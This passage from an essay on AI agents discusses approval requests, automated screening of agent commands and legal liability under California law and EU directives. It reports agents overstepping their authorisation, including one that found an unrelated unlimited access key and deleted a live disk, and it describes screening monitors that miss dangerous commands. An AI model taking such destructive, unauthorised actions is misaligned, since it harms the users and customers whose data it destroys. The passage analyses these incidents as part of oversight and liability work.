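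An agent may also change its plan after approval. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to see more clearly what had changed, and several revised their goals after seeing results. Some wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, not just accept or reject its proposal. A harness could ask for approval again when a change affects the target or adds an irreversible action, without repeating the whole review.

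An agent can ask the user about an assumption before later steps depend on it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps only if the model recognises that it is making an assumption. The aquarium agent could have asked about the child's price but usually estimated it.

### Asking less often

A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turned "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Frequent approval requests take time, and they may use up attention that the user needs to spot a harmful request. Yan's results are the best evidence for frequent requests, since the group asked to approve every action blocked the most. But that group made only 18 decisions, in about two and a half minutes total.

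Developers can avoid many approval requests by making actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. Railway waits 48 hours before erasing a volume, which likewise lets the user correct a mistake after seeing its effect, when it is easier to recognise. A delay suits deletions better than urgent payments, and it protects the user only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

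Limited permissions remove the need for some approval decisions. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, nobody would have needed to review a request to delete a volume. Standing rules can also remove decisions if people choose "allow" or "never", but most participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask", which postponed the decision.

A model can screen the remaining actions before they run, as in auto mode, Claude Code's new default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. At that rate, it would stop about 223 of the 250 harmful actions in the worked example. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about one a day in the example. Canale and Soulis's supervising models also made few unnecessary interventions.

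The 89% may not hold for real mistakes. On 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, the earlier version missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic, which was making the case for its own product, also reports that 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved sessions. Both figures come only from sessions that a safety system had flagged, and people may use the two modes for different work.

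Having a person review the commands that auto mode allows might help less than expected. In the experiment, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them, or 5%, although they rejected 13.6% of all the commands. The commands that the model missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. Together, the model and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the model alone.

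Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its earlier engineering post gives a reason to involve the user in some decisions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could settle whether the agent had consent with a one-word answer, provided the approval request named the history the agent was about to overwrite.

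## Who answers for an agent's action

When a user approves a command that destroys a customer's data, the companies behind the agent can point to the approval, and the user can reply that the approval request never mentioned the data. Someone must bear the loss even if nobody can explain why the model wrote the command. Legal rules differ in how much of the cause a victim must trace before another party has to pay.

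### Several parties and one mistake

Shavit and colleagues use their example of an assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan to show how many parties can share the blame. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable. The company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted that a person confirm each sale. Each can blame the others. In the worst case, the one who pays had no reasonable way to prevent the purchase.

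The white paper proposes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. Developers, deployers and users would agree on basic precautions, and after an accident an investigator would look for whoever had failed to take them. The investigator would compare people's decisions with a written standard, which is easier than explaining a model's output. The white paper doesn't specify how to divide responsibility because that depends on the setting. For example, more of it may belong to the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, but to the company when it sells the agent to consumers as an app.

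Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame for some of its actions. Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame can fall on the nearest person even if that person had little control. A human operator may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A user who approves an agent's bad command after a hundred harmless ones could easily be blamed in this way.

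*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Daniel Tigard, 2021) rejects the idea of a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. A more specific reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a risk they create without knowing when it will cause harm. An engineer could have predicted that an agent with an unlimited key might one day send a wrong command, even though nobody could have predicted that PocketOS's agent would delete that volume on that day.

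Some scholars would make the agent itself a legal person with compulsory insurance, a proposal that Shavit and colleagues mention but do not adopt. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that legal personhood for AI could let companies profit from it and then avoid liability for the harm it does.

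### Negligence

A claimant who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused the damage as a result. A model cannot be negligent in law, because only people and organisations have legal duties. The claimant therefore has to find a careless human decision, such as leaving an unrestricted access key where an agent could read it, and show that it caused the loss.

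Some of these connections are much easier to prove than others. Suppose an agent writes a certain delete command in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a properly tested model would have written it in 60. If proper testing would not have led to any new deletions, careless testing caused 40 of the 100. Civil cases usually require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the damage. A customer who suffered one of the 100 deletions could not meet that standard, because the chance that proper testing would have prevented it is 40%. If the tested model had written the command in 30 runs, the chance would be 70%, which is enough. A key that did not permit deletion would have prevented all 100, so the connection between the key's permissions and the damage is easier to prove.

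The claimant also needs evidence for these figures. To estimate the first, an expert would have to run the agent many times from the stored input. Estimating the second requires a better model, which may not exist. The effect of a limited key is much easier to show, because one test command is enough.

#### The excuse of autonomy

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

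The bill's immediate effect may be small, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's part in an accident. Amendments to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. Under the final text, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and point to the fault of others.

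A company therefore cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent searching unrelated files for a key. Courts may find these two arguments hard to separate. The statute also lets the parties blame one another, as in Shavit and colleagues' example. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill does not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

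#### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for a language system, a negligence claim succeeded without any inquiry into the system. Jake Moffatt had used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 to plan a trip after a grandmother's death. According to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this.

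Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal found the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline had argued that the chatbot's reply contained a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal said a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it. On that reasoning, the airline was responsible for the wrong answer regardless of why the chatbot gave it.

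The claim that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity is the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument. The tribunal's sentence, quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests". Many accounts attribute the claim to Air Canada itself, including a news report that the California committee quotes. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that companies use the defence California has banned.

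The ruling also has limited weight as a precedent. Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in an email discussion among lawyers (Daly, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it had not supplied the relevant part of the contract, so a company that did supply it might succeed. The case also concerned false information, whereas an agent that deletes files raises harder questions about who authorised what.

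Some claims need even less tracing. If a shop owes a customer £40 for a returned kettle and its agent sends only £20, the shop still owes the other £20 under the contract of sale, and the customer does not have to show that anyone was careless.

### Defective products

The European Union is about to introduce a claim that lies between these two. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. After a correction in May 2026, the Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December.

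The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes software that customers use over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Older products remain under a directive from 1985, but a software update that substantially changes a product's risks can bring it under the new rules. A company that gives an existing agent a much more capable model might therefore bring the agent under the new rules.

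#### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must presume that the product is defective if any of the following is true:

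- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If the claimant proves the defect and it typically causes this kind of damage, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is probable. According to the preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally, or even why this makes the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

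These rules fit the evidence on agents fairly well. Experts often disagree about which step of a failed run was decisive, but a claimant may not need to identify one. Someone whose agent wiped a live disk when asked to clear a test folder could argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might reply that the agent makes such a mistake once in a million runs and is as safe as anyone can expect. The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so both sides could use repeated tests as evidence.

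The preamble makes clear that a warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by stating that an agent can make mistakes. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. After the public reports of 2025 and 2026, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known that agents sometimes run destructive commands.

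#### Who can claim

The Directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, a loss the 1985 directive did not list. It excludes data that the owner uses even partly for work, and purely financial losses, such as money an agent sends to the wrong account.

SaaStr and PocketOS would therefore have had no claim under the Directive for their business records. The developer who lost a personal project to the Prisma command would have come closer to having a claim, if the site had no professional use. Even then, a court could have reduced the compensation because the developer had connected the agent to the only live database. The Directive covers the cost of recovering data, but losing data that the owner can restore from a backup at no cost may not count as a financial loss.

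In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals, for any type of damage. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so European businesses depend mainly on their contracts and on national negligence laws. In the proposal, the Commission had warned that courts might adapt those laws to AI case by case, leaving companies unsure what they would have to pay for or insure.

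### Duties to keep records

A duty to disclose evidence is of little use if nobody recorded the evidence. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. However, studies of approval steps suggest that even attentive reviewers miss many mistakes.

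None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety laws. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. That was six days before the first group of duties was due to begin. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their designs change significantly.

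The delay also weakens the new product liability rules. According to their preamble, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the means to keep a log that the law requires. The AI Act will not require any such log until December 2027, although other laws may. Even after that, an agent that repairs code or answers a shop's customers will usually fall outside the high-risk category that the requirement covers. If the agent's maker keeps no log, it has none to disclose, and the claimant has to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

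A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but a company may delete its logs after six months. Article 12 also does not specify that the log must include the full input the model received.

Regulators have stronger powers than victims. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems and keep the data it needs to check whether they obey the Act. Such an order could preserve evidence after a serious accident, but it does not give victims a right to see that evidence.

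### One deletion and four companies

Suppose in 2027 a family in the EU keeps the only copies of its photographs with a small storage company. The company asks an agent to clear a test folder. The agent finds an access key with unlimited permissions in an unrelated file and uses it to delete the live disk, which held the photographs and the company's own accounts. The cloud host erases the disk at once. One firm developed the model and another built the agent around it. Both products reached the market after 8 December 2026.

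| Company | Careless decision to allege | What it might try to prove | Records it probably holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Releasing a model that often exceeds its instructions | The agent's design caused the defect | Test results, model versions, faults on its servers |
| Agent's maker | Letting the agent use any key it finds | The agent was as safe as people can expect | Assembled inputs, tool calls, approval settings |
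| Storage company | Leaving an unlimited key in a file and keeping no backup | It took reasonable care | The request, permissions, backup settings |
| Cloud host | Erasing live disks without a delay | It carried out a valid request | The deletion request, the key used, any surviving copies |

The family's simplest claim may be against the storage company, which had agreed to keep the photographs. To claim for breach of contract, the family would probably not need to know that an agent was involved. But the company may have limited its liability in its terms, as far as consumer law allows, or be unable to pay.

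The family could also sue the agent's maker under the Directive, although it never bought the agent. If the family presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the storage company's account of the deletion, the maker would have to disclose the evidence it holds. If the maker refused, the court would presume a defect. The maker could not reduce what it owes the family by blaming the storage company for the key, because another party's carelessness does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The maker might argue that the photographs were business data because a company stored them, and the Directive does not clearly settle that point.

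The model developer is liable if the model was a defective component that made the agent defective. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent maker's instructions, but it would have to trace the fault itself. It could replay the run from the stored input with a different harness and count the deletions, but it would need the maker's records. The maker could not rule out a fault on the developer's servers without the developer's help.

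The Directive might not apply to the storage company if it only used the agent. But if its storage service counts as software, the company is a manufacturer, and the host's service may be a component of that software. The family could then argue that a service that allows immediate, permanent deletion is unsafe. A host that delays deletions made through its website but not those made through its API, as Railway did, would have trouble arguing that a delay was impractical.

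Even if the family wins, it may receive little. The Directive covers financial losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files, but compensation for the sentimental value of the photographs depends on national law. The storage company cannot claim the cost of its lost accounts under the Directive. It would have to show that the agent's maker or the host broke a contract or was negligent, and either could reply that the company had left the key in the file.

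In California, the family would have to prove negligence or rely on other state law. California law would bar the model developer, the agent's maker and the storage company from arguing in their defence that the agent acted autonomously. The ban would not cover the host, which neither developed nor used the agent, but the host would have little use for that defence. All four could still dispute causation and blame one another.

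### Control over permissions or the origin of the fault

These rules leave open which of the companies should ultimately bear the loss. One approach places it on whoever controlled what the agent could do, and the other on whoever introduced the fault.

Singapore's guidance is close to the first approach. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) launched it in January 2026 as advice to companies, according to its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

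The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published a version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. Under the framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and no more than the person who authorises it has. Companies should enforce these limits with access controls rather than written instructions to the model. They should also set out each supplier's obligations in a contract and ask for logs of tool calls and keys with limited scope. If a supplier cannot provide these, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

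One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could undo it. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and security settings. If the agent did change a live system, an investigator could ask who had given it access before trying to explain the model's output.

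The main argument for assigning responsibility by control is that the evidence is simple. A record of permissions shows who issued a key and what it allowed. The party that pays also has a clear way to avoid paying again.

But several parties may share control over permissions. PocketOS left its token in a file, but Railway decided which kinds of token customers could create. A rule based on control would have to consider both decisions. Such a rule also helps less when the agent needs the permission to do its job, such as issuing refunds. If the deploying company always paid for mistaken refunds, the model's developer would have less reason to prevent them. The person who nominally approves each refund could also be blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent, becoming the crumple zone that Elish described.

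The case for holding responsible the party whose system produced the fault is strongest when only that party could have found or fixed it. No customer could have discovered the compiler bug that altered some of Claude's outputs. A developer that fixes such a bug protects every customer, while a deploying company can protect only itself. It also seems unfair to hold a company responsible for a fault in someone else's servers if it set sensible limits on its agent.

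Finding the origin of an agent's harmful action is difficult because failure attribution is still unreliable. If victims had to identify the origin before anyone compensated them, they would bear the loss whenever it remained unclear. Companies would also have a reason to keep poor logs.

It is therefore better to compensate the victim first and let the companies trace the fault among themselves afterwards. They hold the logs, can afford experts, and can agree in advance on what to record. The Directive partly works this way. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. Even successfully tracing the fault may not change who pays, because a manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small software supplier. The Directive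 upholds that agreement even if the supplier's component caused the damage.
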